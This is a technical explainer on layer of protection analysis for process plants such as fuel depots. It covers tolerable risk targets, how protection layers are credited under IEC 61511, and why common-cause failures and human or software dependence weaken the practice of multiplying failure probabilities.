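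A steeper line would treat one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each. HSE cited research that questioned whether the formula should include this aversion to large accidents. It has since withdrawn the guidance. The line was always less firmly established than the limits for individuals, and even while the guidance applied, HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements for purely societal risk.

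### Individual, societal and scenario risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular person dies from any of the hazards they face. Companies usually calculate it for the hazards of one site. Societal risk describes how often accidents at the site kill a given number of people. LOPA calculates scenario risk, which is how often one scenario leads to its harmful consequence.

An accident's frequency can differ from the risk it poses to any one person. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an accident that kills any one of six operators who share the work. If it happens 0.00006 times a year, each operator's risk of being killed by it is 0.00001 a year.

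In another of their examples, an accident kills six of a site's 30 operators and four of its eight maintenance technicians. An operator therefore has a one-in-five chance of dying in the accident, and a technician has a one-in-two chance. The technicians are at greater risk from this accident even though more operators die in it. The operators may still have the higher individual risk overall, because they face more hazards elsewhere on the site.

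Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, say companies often confuse these measures. One mistake is to start from an individual limit of 0.00001 a year and conclude that an accident affecting ten people needs a limit of 0.000001. A worker's individual risk does not depend on how many colleagues die in the same accident. The number of deaths matters for societal risk, which needs its own criterion.

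A company can also lower individual risk without preventing any deaths. If it employed 12 operators on rotation instead of six, each would face half the risk, but the accident would kill someone just as often. HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, which prevents a company from claiming that a hazard is small because it keeps replacing the people who work near it.

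LOPA is poorly suited to societal risk, because assessing it means combining many scenarios with different numbers of deaths. HSE recommends that a fuel depot's site-wide societal risk assessment include any scenario that could kill more than ten people. Stanley and colleagues also prefer more detailed methods than LOPA for accidents of that size.

### Dividing a site's limit among scenarios

A limit for individual risk covers many scenarios, so a LOPA analyst needs to know how much of it to allow for each one. Suppose a company decides that no worker should face a risk of death above 0.0001 a year from all its process hazards combined. Its hazard study finds 20 scenarios that could kill the same worker. Dividing the limit equally allows 0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005 a year for each scenario, or one death in 200,000 years.

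This is the permitted frequency of the worker's death. The event itself may happen more often if the worker is sometimes away:

allowed event frequency = scenario's share of the limit ÷ (probability that the worker is present × probability that the event kills a worker who is present)

If the event kills anyone within reach, the second probability is 1, and the result depends only on the fraction of time the worker is there.

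| Share of the year the worker is present | Allowed event frequency per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.000005 | 200,000 years |
| 0.2, about 1,750 hours | 0.000025 | 40,000 years |
| 0.02, about 175 hours | 0.00025 | 4,000 years |

Moving from the second row to the third cuts the required RRF by a factor of ten, although the equipment is the same. The reduction is valid only if the worker's presence is unrelated to the event. It would not apply to an operator who is connecting a hose when it comes loose. If the analyst has already included presence as a conditional modifier in the accident frequency, they have to compare the result with 0.000005, because using the larger figure would count the worker's absence twice.

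The allowance also accounts only for the risk to each individual. If five workers take turns and each is present for a fifth of the year, someone is always there. When an event that kills whoever is present happens 0.000025 times a year, each worker's risk of death is 0.000005 a year, but the expected number of deaths at the site is 0.000025 a year, five times as high.

Equal shares are convenient but not required. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance from the regulators who jointly enforce the COMAH regulations, uses the same division by 20 in an example about environmental damage. It also lets companies give different scenarios different shares. A scenario that exceeds its share is a reason to examine the site's total more closely, but it does not prove that the whole site is intolerable, because other scenarios may use much less than their shares.

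Many companies don't count the major accidents that a person or site might face. They assume there are about ten similar ones and divide the tolerable frequency by ten, which Stanley and colleagues describe as a widely accepted rule of thumb. Nuclear inspectors used the same factor in 1992. ONR's copy of their document gives an objective of no more than one serious release of a specified size in a million reactor-years, and a working rule that no single sequence of faults should exceed one in ten million.

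The shortcut can hide the site's true risk. If 50 scenarios threaten the same worker and each just meets a target of one tenth of the limit, every worksheet shows an acceptable result, but the worker's total risk is five times the limit. Adding up the risks from all the scenarios reveals the problem. The COMAH regulators expect this total in a full safety demonstration, but they accept individual targets for everyday decisions because recalculating the whole site each time would take too long. The total still leaves out any scenarios that the hazard study missed, so a cautious company would keep part of its limit in reserve.

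### Company targets and risk matrices

A risk matrix puts these decisions into a table, with the severity of the consequence on one side and frequency on the other. Each cell shows whether that combination is acceptable, so an analyst can read off a target without working through the reasons for it.

HSE published a matrix for fuel tanks after Buncefield. Stanley and colleagues derived a set of targets from the societal line that HSE has now withdrawn. For one death, the line's upper boundary is 0.01 a year. For an existing site, they take the middle of the region below that boundary, 0.001 a year, and divide by ten to allow for other scenarios, which gives 0.0001 a year. For a new site, they start from the broadly acceptable boundary, also 0.0001 a year, and divide by ten to get 0.00001.

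| Deaths in the accident | HSE matrix, broadly acceptable below | Stanley and colleagues, existing site | Stanley and colleagues, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 a year | 0.0001 a year | 0.00001 a year |
| 2 | 0.000001 a year | 0.00005 a year | 0.000005 a year |
| 10 | 0.000001 a year | 0.00001 a year | 0.000001 a year |

The HSE matrix puts two to ten deaths in a single band, so its limit is the same for two deaths as for ten. The targets for a new site match the matrix at one death and at ten.

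Stanley and colleagues accept more risk at existing sites because a strict target could force old plants to install protection whose benefit does not justify its cost. HSE applies similar reasoning to housing near chemical plants. It generally advises against a significant new housing development where the individual risk is above 10 in a million a year, and does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million. These limits can be strict because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering a plant that already has neighbours.

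The risk reduction required of the safety function depends on the target. For the petrol tank, which has 0.012 fatal fires a year without a trip, the requirements are as follows.

| Tolerable frequency per year | Required RRF | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 120 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 1,200 | 3 |
| 0.000001 | 12,000 | 4 |

A tenfold change in the target changes the required SIL by one level. Under the targets Stanley and colleagues propose, a tank at an existing site would need a SIL 2 trip, while an identical tank at a new site would need a SIL 3 trip.

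In practice the differences between companies can be larger. IEC 61511 leaves each company to set its own targets, and Stanley and colleagues report that similar sites with similar hazards sometimes use figures that are orders of magnitude apart. Two identical tanks could then need trips two levels apart because their owners set different targets.

Some variation is reasonable, since the target for one scenario depends on how many other scenarios share the limit. Stanley and colleagues add that British regulators usually expect a company's criteria to be at least as strict as HSE's. A regulator can check this only if the company explains what its target covers. Chambers and Pearson (2011) found in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that many studies that depots submitted after Buncefield did not explain this.

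A company may use a single risk matrix for deaths, pollution and financial loss, and for everything from a quick hazard review to a full quantitative risk assessment (QRA). Its users may not know whether a cell refers to one scenario or to the whole site. If an analyst applies a whole-site limit to a single scenario, every safety function designed to that limit will be too weak. Individual risk does not fit on such a matrix, because its severity is always the death of one person.

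Britain is now reconsidering who should make these decisions for nuclear sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk, to correct what the taskforce saw as an overly conservative culture. In its response, also titled *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the UK Government promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. The panel's work concerns nuclear power, so it does not in itself change the figures for chemical plants or fuel depots.

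### When the scenario meets its target

A LOPA worksheet ends when the calculated frequency falls to the target. Under British law, if that target lies between HSE's two limits, the company still has to show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable. Stanley and colleagues warn that people can lose sight of this requirement, known as the ALARP principle, during LOPA.

HSE's withdrawn guidance reduced this duty to two questions for the company: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A company could answer the second by showing that a measure's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008.

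Suppose the trip on an existing tank brings the frequency of a single death down to the target of 0.0001 a year. A further measure, costing £20,000, would reduce it to 0.00001. Over 20 years this would prevent an average of 0.00009 × 20 = 0.0018 deaths, a benefit worth about £3,000, so the measure costs almost seven times its benefit. HSE expected companies to spend more than the benefit, and by a larger factor as the risk approached the intolerable limit. The guidance mentioned 10 as a possible maximum but left the factor for each level of risk unclear, so the calculation alone cannot determine whether the company should buy the measure.

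If the same fire would kill ten people, the benefit rises to about £30,000 and the measure is worth its cost without any such factor. Avoided damage and clean-up costs would raise the benefit further. Under LOPA, the analysis would end in both cases once the targets were met.

A company can reduce this problem by aiming for the broadly acceptable limit, where HSE usually accepts established good practice as sufficient. The company must then follow that practice even if it calculates that less would be enough. For large petrol tanks, HSE's benchmark is a fully automatic overfill trip that meets at least SIL 1. A depot whose LOPA shows no remaining gap would still have to fit one or explain why doing so was not reasonably practicable.

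## What a cause or a protection layer may be credited with

Crediting one more layer with a PFD of 0.1 takes a single line on the worksheet and lowers the required SIL by one level, as much as raising the tolerable frequency tenfold. IEC 61511 therefore sets tests that a safeguard must pass before it counts as a layer. It also limits the credit for ordinary control equipment, whether that equipment causes a scenario or protects against it.

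### Four tests

Chambers and Pearson, who worked for HSE and its laboratory, quote four tests from Part 3 of the standard. Most of the examples below come from HSE's guidance on fuel tanks, and each concerns only the test in its row.

| Test | Requirement | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The design addresses one particular hazardous event | A trip that closes the inlet valve at very high level | A bund, the wall around a tank, as protection against a vapour cloud explosion |
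| Independence | Neither the initiating event nor the failure of another credited layer can disable it | An operator's response to a separate alarm after the gauge sticks | The same response after that operator forgot to stop the transfer |
| Dependability | The design deals with both breakdowns and design errors, so the plant can count on it | A relief valve of the right size with a good inspection history | A gas detector in a place that the vapour may not reach |
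| Auditability | The plant can check regularly that it still works | Tank inspections at set times under a written procedure, with records | A glance at the tanks when someone happens to walk past |

The bund holds spilled petrol, so it may count as a layer against river pollution, but it does not stop the petrol from evaporating into an explosive cloud. An analyst therefore has to judge each safeguard separately for each scenario.

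The same is true of people. An operator whose gauge has stuck may well respond to an alarm from a separate sensor. But HSE warns that an operator's response to an alarm may deserve no credit if the scenario began because that same operator forgot the transfer. Whatever distracted the operator may still be distracting them when the alarm sounds.

HSE recommends auditing an operator's response with something comparable to the functional test of a trip, such as an emergency exercise or a test of the communications, and not only by checking training records.

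AIChE's longer list of seven attributes includes access security and management of change, which concern who can alter a layer and what happens when someone does. An alarm that passes every test on the day of the study can lose its value a month later if a technician raises its set point.

### Detection, decision and action

To be effective, a layer needs the means to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. HSE treats a measure that lacks any one of these as an improvement to another layer.

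Suppose the depot installs a separate high-level sensor and an alarm, but only the refinery at the other end of the pipeline can stop the flow. If the alarm sounds and nobody at the refinery answers the operator's call, the tank overflows even though the sensor and alarm both worked. The alarm counts as a protection layer only if the operator has a dependable way to stop the flow, such as a valve at the depot.

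The PFD also has to cover every part of the layer, as Chambers and Pearson point out. If the sensor and alarm fail on 2 demands in 100, the operator on 5 and the valve on 3, the layer's PFD is about 0.1. An analyst who entered only the 0.02 for the sensor and alarm would claim about five times the risk reduction the layer provides.

A complete layer can still act too late. Kenexis's training course, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, gives credit for an alarm response only if someone is always present to hear the alarm and has about 20 minutes to act. If a tank 20 metres across fills at 500 cubic metres an hour, the level rises about 1.6 metres an hour, so an alarm set 30 centimetres below the overflow point gives the operator 11 minutes. The alarm would have to be set 53 centimetres below the overflow point to give 20 minutes.

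A gas detector responds only after the tank has overflowed, which leaves less time to act. Someone has to identify the overflowing tank and close a valve that no other credited layer uses, without walking into the vapour. In still air the cloud may remain explosive for some time after the flow stops. HSE adds that if the procedure sends staff out to look for the leak, a failure of this layer can expose more people to the explosion.

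Some depots have software that warns of a stuck gauge or reminds the operator that a transfer is nearly complete. These aids rely on the same operator who already has to stop the transfer, so HSE counts them as part of the BPCS. They may justify a lower error rate for that operator, but not once the operator starts waiting for the reminder, because the depot then depends on software that nobody designed as a safety system.

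Training makes the operator more likely to respond correctly, but it cannot detect a high level or close a valve. The usual PFD for an alarm response is already the value for a trained operator with a written procedure, so a separate credit for training would count the same benefit twice.

An emergency procedure has a similar limitation, because people can follow it only once they know about the danger. HSE lists warning systems and evacuation among the measures that may limit the harm from an overflow. To earn credit, these measures and the written procedure would have to pass the tests together, as one system that detects the overflow, warns everyone and leaves enough time to escape. Chambers and Pearson report that the cloud at Buncefield ignited about 26 minutes after the tank began to overflow.

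### Typical values

Many teams start from standard values. The Kenexis course gives these frequencies for common initiating events.

| Initiating event | Times a year |
|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 |
| Operator error in a monthly task | 0.1 |
| Operator error in a daily task | 1 |
| Pump or compressor fails | 0.1 |

Its values for protection layers are as follows.

| Layer | PFD | RRF |
|---|---|---|
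| BPCS control loop | 0.1 | 10 |
| Operator response to an alarm | 0.1 | 10 |
| Two check valves, clean service | 0.1 | 10 |
| Spring-loaded relief valve, clean service | 0.01 | 100 |
| Bursting disc, clean service | 0.01 | 100 |
| SIL 1 SIF | 0.1 | 10 |
| SIL 2 SIF | 0.01 | 100 |
| SIL 3 SIF | 0.001 | 1,000 |

All of these are powers of ten, which suits an order-of-magnitude method. The figures for operator error imply about one mistake every 120 times someone does a monthly task and one every 365 times someone does a daily task. HSE prefers to calculate such frequencies directly, by multiplying the number of times a year someone does the task by the probability of an error each time. For example, 100 transfers a year with an error probability of 0.002 each would give the tank's 0.2 wrong-tank deliveries a year.

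A relief valve gets ten times as much credit as an operator, but only if it is large enough for the scenario, the plant tests it, and its inspection history shows that it works reliably. It also has to be in clean service, because dirty material can plug it.

For each SIL, the table uses the lowest RRF in the band. *Functional safety* (Generowicz, 2016) likewise describes SIL 1, 2 and 3 as risk reduction of at least 10, 100 and 1,000. An analyst who knows only that an existing trip is SIL 2 therefore credits it with an RRF of 100, even though a full calculation might give 400.

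### Where the figures should come from

A standard table cannot show how often the gauges at a particular depot fail. HSE therefore prefers data from the operation under review, or at least from a similar one. Chambers and Pearson list seven kinds of evidence:

- records from the site itself
- records from similar sites
- systematic analysis, for example with fault trees
- failure databases for the industry
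- general failure databases
- published literature
- manufacturers' figures

They do not claim that this is a strict ranking, although the list begins with site records and ends with manufacturers' figures.

Manufacturers may measure failure rates in ideal conditions or predict them from a model. A manufacturer's failure rate for a radar level sensor covers only the sensor itself, although its reliability also depends on how well the installer sets it up. A depot's own record of misleading tank readings includes problems with the sensor, the set-up, the display and the people who use it.

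With published tables, the reader seldom knows whether the data came from a similar process or whether anyone recorded the failures carefully. Several books can also repeat the same original figure, so their agreement may not be evidence that it is correct. Chambers and Pearson treat identical values in two sources as a warning sign.

Site records are useful only if they contain enough events, and a single safety device fails too rarely for that. An analyst can instead compare independent sources and choose a cautious value from the range. The record also has to describe the equipment now in use. Derbyshire (2016) reports in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means for the process industry* that plants must identify the exact revision of any device they select on its past performance. If the device changes, they have to decide whether the old evidence still applies.

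Human error is harder to estimate than equipment failure, because an operator's reliability can change from hour to hour with fatigue, stress or illness. Specialists at HSE told Chambers and Pearson that an error probability of 0.001 is very low for an operator and needs strong evidence. Where records are lacking, the analyst should describe the task step by step, identify the possible errors and estimate their probabilities with an established method, such as the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). HEART starts with a probability for the general type of task and adjusts it for conditions that make mistakes more likely.

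If a site has records of human error, the recorded error rate already reflects its training and checks. Lowering that rate to credit those measures would count them twice.

### Limits on ordinary control equipment

An analyst may not assume that a basic process control system (BPCS) causes fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour unless the system conforms to IEC 61511. This limit equals 0.0876 failures a year, or about one in 11 years, and companies commonly round it to 0.1 a year. HSE applies the limit even when the site's records show a lower rate. If the records show a higher rate, the analyst has to use that rate instead.

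The limit covers the whole control function. Chambers and Pearson give an example with the following dangerous failure rates.

| Part | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 3.5 |
| Logic | 1.5 |
| Valve | 5 |
| Whole function | 10 |

Each part fails less often than the limit of 10 per million hours, but their combined failure rate only just meets it. An analyst who looked at the parts separately could claim a rate for the function that the standard does not allow.

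Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member of the American committee for the standard since 1994, admits in the company's podcast that the limit is pessimistic. If every loop failed once in ten years, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten failures a year. He doubts that plants see that many. He defends the limit because SIL 1 begins at the same failure rate on the per-hour scale. A company that assumes a lower rate in effect claims that its ordinary controller is as good as a SIL 1 safety function. It may do so, but it then has to design, test and manage the controller as a SIL 1 safety function.

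He also notes that staff often change an ordinary control system without the formal review that a safety system would require. A recently changed setting can therefore cause a failure despite years of good records. HSE gives much the same reason for not letting site records override this limit, although it generally prefers them.

Assuming that the petrol tank's gauge sticks 0.08 times a year brought the required trip to the edge of SIL 2, but the rule doesn't allow a frequency that low for an ordinary control system. The analyst must use at least 0.0876 a year, which gives about 0.0108 fatal fires a year without a trip. The required RRF is then about 1,080, so the trip still has to be SIL 3.

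When the BPCS is a protection layer instead of a cause, it can be credited with an RRF of at most 10, because a higher claim would again put ordinary equipment inside the SIL 1 band. According to Derbyshire, the first edition of the standard required the RRF to be less than 10, and the second edition allows exactly 10, which most analysts already used. The plant still has to document the function and test it often enough to justify the credit.

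### Several control layers and very large claims

The second edition of IEC 61511 limits how many protection layers an analyst may credit to a basic process control system (BPCS) that does not conform to the standard. The analyst may credit at most one layer if a BPCS failure starts the scenario, and at most two if something else does.

In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains the rule using the example of a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the burners down to a minimum flame when the flow is low. It can also sound an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so that an operator responds.

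Suppose a pump outside the control system fails 0.1 times a year. The analyst may credit both the alarm and the minimum-flame function, each with a 0.1 probability of failing when needed, which leaves 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 dangerous events a year. If the flow control loop is instead what fails, at the same rate, the analyst may credit only one layer, which leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 events a year. That layer will usually be the alarm, because the minimum-flame function tends to use the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

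Two layers in one control system can be independent enough only if they have separate sensors, separate input and output cards, and separate valves or other final devices. In Marszal's fault-tree calculations, two layers that share only the central processor can reach a combined RRF of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000. A standby processor does not solve the problem, because it takes over only if the system detects the fault in the main processor, and because the two processors have some components in common.

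Some companies avoid these judgements by giving no credit to any BPCS layer when the BPCS is the cause, which HSE describes as the simplest approach. This may lead to a stronger trip than necessary, but the company doesn't have to prove how separate two functions in the same system are.

The second edition also added requirements for cases where instruments together must provide an RRF above 10,000 (IEC, 2020). According to Kenexis' *When All Your Eggs Are BPCS and SIS Protection Layers*, a company must then look again for a safer process or a protection that does not depend on instruments, and reconsider the common-cause failures that could disable several instrumented layers at once. If it still needs such a high RRF, it must quantify how the layers depend on each other.

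The rule applies to the total risk reduction, so splitting it among several layers does not avoid the rule. Suppose the depot sets the tolerable frequency of the fatal fire at only 0.000001 per year and gives its control-system alarm a separate sensor. If the alarm has an RRF of 10 against both causes, the trip needs an RRF of 3,000, which is SIL 3. The alarm and trip together provide an RRF of 30,000, so the depot still has to meet the extra requirements.

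For some processes the company has few alternatives. Kenexis gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor in which a runaway reaction could release hydrogen and hydrocarbons. Only instruments protect against that hazard, and the reaction can start to run away at least once in ten years. In such cases Kenexis uses fault trees to show all the layers that each component's failure would affect.

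### Why a SIL requires more than a calculated PFD

These limits depend on whether equipment conforms to IEC 61511 because a failure rate describes only some of the ways equipment can fail. It describes random hardware failures, such as a valve seizing or a circuit burning out unpredictably. Across many similar devices, these failures happen at a steady enough rate to estimate, and the formula λτ/2 converts that rate into a PFD.

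A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software, installation or operating procedure. Suppose an engineer miscalculates the tank's capacity and sets the trip above the level at which petrol overflows. Technicians test the sensor, logic and valve every year and find no faults, and the calculated PFD is 0.01. When the gauge sticks, the tank overflows before the trip acts, as it would on every later demand.

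The depot would find the error only by checking the set point against the real tank. More frequent tests or a second trip with the same setting would not help.

The standards try to prevent such a mistake rather than assign it a failure rate. They control how people specify, build, check and change the system, with stricter requirements for higher SILs. In Derbyshire's example, a technician who wants to test a trip may have to get through 25 pages of project history before reaching the instructions, and may stop using the document. The second edition therefore requires the safety specification to be clear and precise.

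It also requires companies to repeat their functional safety assessment periodically while the plant is running. If technicians disable a safety function for testing or repair, the company must limit how long it stays disabled and provide other protection in the meantime. None of these measures changes λ or τ in the calculation, but each addresses a way a trip with a good calculated PFD could fail to act.

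Systematic errors matter more when several functions share equipment, because one programming mistake can disable all of them. IEC explains that the first edition's measures against systematic errors were meant mainly for independent functions up to SIL 3, while plants increasingly ran several functions through shared automation systems. VDE's *DIN CLC IEC/TR 61511-4* (2021), a description of the German version of IEC's report, emphasises functional safety management over calculation.

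The evidence for the quality of the engineering work is indirect. An assessor can confirm that competent people wrote the specification and that others checked it, but cannot count the mistakes they missed.

A SIL also depends on that quality, so two trips with the same calculated PFD can be given very different credit. A trip that fails 0.02 times a year and is tested every six months has a PFD of 0.005, or an RRF of 200, which is within SIL 2. If the trip does not comply with IEC 61511, HSE allows an RRF of at most 10, and even that needs justification because such a trip is unlikely to have had a reliability assessment.

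## Independence: when failure probabilities may be multiplied

Suppose the petrol tank has an alarm layer with a PFD of 0.1 and a trip with a PFD of 0.01. LOPA multiplies them and concludes that one demand in a thousand gets past both. That is correct only if the trip works as well on the demands the alarm missed as it does on all the others. The general rule for two layers, A and B, is:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed)

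The last factor is the conditional probability that B fails on a demand, given that A has already failed. LOPA replaces it with B's ordinary PFD. With more layers, the method assumes that each layer's PFD still holds after the initiating event has happened and every earlier layer has failed.

If the trip fails on 5 of every 100 demands that the alarm missed, both fail on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of all demands, five times the LOPA figure. In the worst case, the trip fails only when the alarm has also failed, so both fail on 0.01 of demands and the alarm provides no risk reduction beyond the trip's.

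### Separation, diversity and independence

Engineers usually try to meet the independence test in IEC 61511 by separating the layers or making them different from one another, but neither guarantees that their failure probabilities can be multiplied.

Physical separation means that the layers have their own equipment, in different places where possible, so a fire or a broken cable at one does not affect the others. Diversity means that the layers use different designs, such as a mechanical float and a radar sensor. Statistical independence means that one layer is equally likely to fail whether or not another has failed.

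Two identical sensors on opposite sides of the tank are separate, but both can act too late if the tank's capacity was miscalculated. A float and a radar sensor are diverse, but neither can stop the flow if both rely on the same valve and it seizes. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, criticised software engineers for using these words loosely. They had claimed that "independent" development of different programs would produce "independent" failures.

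The main sources of dependence all have plausible examples at the tank.

| Source of dependence | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | The operator and the trip close the same valve | A second valve |
| Utility | One power supply feeds both sensors | Separate supplies, or a valve that closes when power fails |
| Maintenance crew | A technician miscalibrates both sensors on the same day | Different technicians, or tests on different dates |
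| Design assumption | Both set points rely on the same wrong tank capacity | A check against the real tank |
| Difficult demand | An unusually fast delivery leaves too little time for either layer | Set points that allow for the fastest possible delivery |

Difficult demands are the easiest to overlook, because the layers may have no part, supplier or technician in common.

### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure assumes that a fixed share of each layer's failures, β (beta), also disables the other layer, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two layers with the same PFD, p:

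P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two layers has a PFD of 0.01 and β is 0.1, shared causes disable both layers on 0.001 of demands. This leaves each layer a 0.009 probability of failing independently, so independent failures coincide on 0.009² ≈ 0.00008 of demands. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two PFDs, so the layers provide an RRF of about 925 instead of 10,000.

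Adding a third layer that the same causes also disable reduces only the 0.00008 chance that the layers fail separately on the same demand. All three layers still fail together on one in 1,000 demands, whereas multiplying their failure probabilities would give one in a million.

Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne and colleagues that had some hardware data supporting values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. If each layer has a PFD of 0.01, the probability of joint failure at those values is between about 0.0008 and 0.004. Bourne and colleagues also considered a three-component system that works if at least two components work and may fail on at most one demand in a thousand. If the components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of up to 0.018. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit was only about 0.005.

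Littlewood doubts that β stays constant when engineers improve a layer. If better components cut each layer's separate failures from 0.009 to 0.0009 but don't affect the shared causes, each layer's PFD falls from 0.01 to 0.0019, but the two still fail together on 0.001 of demands. β therefore rises from 0.1 to about 0.53, and an analyst who kept the old value would calculate a joint failure probability of about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether real improvements reduce shared and separate failures equally.

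### Two operators checking the same tank

After Buncefield, one depot submitted a study in which an operator read the tank level from the gauge and a colleague dipped the tank to check the reading. The operator then used the confirmed level to calculate the remaining room in the tank and set the point at which the delivery would stop. The study gave each person an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a combined probability of one in a million.

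Specialists in human reliability told Chambers and Pearson that two operators at the same site, or an operator and a supervisor, are unlikely to make errors independently. Someone who already knows the gauge reading may not look closely at a dip that seems to agree with it. Chambers and Pearson recommend the dependence model in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. The analyst judges how closely the two people's actions are linked and chooses one of five levels of dependence. The results for this study follow, with p as the colleague's ordinary error probability.

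| Dependence | Colleague errs, given that the operator erred | Value for p = 0.001 | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.00005 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.14 | 0.00014 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The formula for low dependence works as if the colleague automatically repeated the mistake one time in 20 and erred at the ordinary rate the other 19 times. The check therefore reduces errors by a factor of at most 20, however careful the colleague is. Even low dependence makes the combined error about 50 times as likely as the study claimed, and high dependence makes it 500 times as likely.

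The value of 0.001 also lacked support, since it came from a generic table of unknown origin. If each person errs once in a hundred times and the dependence between them is moderate, the probability that both err is 0.0015, which is higher than the study claimed for one person working alone.

According to Chambers and Pearson, HSE's guidance on fuel tanks warns that a second check may not reduce the overall error probability at all. A check can be credited only if it is a formal step in a procedure and is independent, effective and recorded. The dip in this example also confirms only the level, so it will not reveal an error if the first operator then miscalculates the remaining room.

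### Why separately built layers fail on the same demands

Suppose two teams build protective software for the same purpose, without sharing code or speaking to each other. On 99 percent of demands, software of this kind fails with probability 0.001. The other 1 percent are difficult, and on those it fails with probability 0.9.

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | One layer fails | Both layers fail |
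|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Difficult | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average over all demands | 1 | 0.00999 | 0.0081 |

Each layer has a PFD of about 0.01, so LOPA would calculate a joint failure probability of 0.0001. The true value is 81 times as high because a difficult demand is likely to make both layers fail. When one layer fails, there is a 90 percent chance that the demand was difficult, so the other layer's probability of failure rises from 0.01 to 0.81.

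*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) derived the general result. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately developed program fails on demand x, and let μ be the average of θ over all demands, which is the PFD of one program. Because the teams work separately, the probability that two programs both fail on demand x is θ(x)². The probability of joint failure is the average of θ² over all demands.

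The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It is the average of (θ − μ)², which multiplies out to the average of θ² minus μ². Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = μ² + variance of θ

Multiplying the PFDs gives only μ², which is 0.0001 in the example. The variance adds the other 0.008. Multiplication is correct for programs developed this way only if the variance is zero, which requires every demand to be equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. Even programs that fail on half of all demands would fail independently if every demand had the same 50 percent chance of making a program fail.

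Adding more layers of the same kind helps very little. Ten of them would all fail on a difficult demand with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which means they would all fail on about 0.0035 of all demands. Multiplying the ten layers' overall failure probabilities would give a probability with 20 zeros after the decimal point.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how the difficulty of inputs varies in practice, so they made up several distributions. In one, no input caused more than 10 percent of programs to fail, and the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. They wanted the majority vote of a group of programs to be wrong on less than one input in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but under their model it took 17.

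Hardware behaves in a similar way. Littlewood describes a model that Hughes developed separately, in which operating conditions replace inputs. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. If conditions that occur one time in ten stop every pump of that type, and no other conditions stop any, both pumps fail one time in ten and the spare adds no protection. If each pump instead has a 0.1 chance of failing under any conditions, independently of the other, both fail one time in a hundred. Tests of a single pump would give a PFD of 0.1 in both cases.

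The software model is also hard to apply to a particular plant, because its formula gives an average over possible pairs of programs and a plant owns only one pair. A finished program normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so it either fails on demand x or does not. θ(x) is the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on x. The plant's own pair may have no failing inputs in common or may fail on exactly the same ones.

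### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first large test of the independence assumption. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the versions run together, and a voter accepts the majority answer. The calculated benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

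Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more random cases and compared the 241 results it produced for each case with those of a program that earlier researchers had tested extensively.

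The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, while Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. Eight versions failed at once on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level by a wide margin.

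Their tables also show how much depends on the choice of pair. Each pair below has one version from each university.

| Versions | Failures of each in a million cases | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 failed on every case that version 8 failed. Used together as two protection layers, they would be no better than version 8 alone, but multiplying their failure probabilities would underestimate their joint failure probability by a factor of about a thousand. Versions 6 and 22 failed together only slightly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

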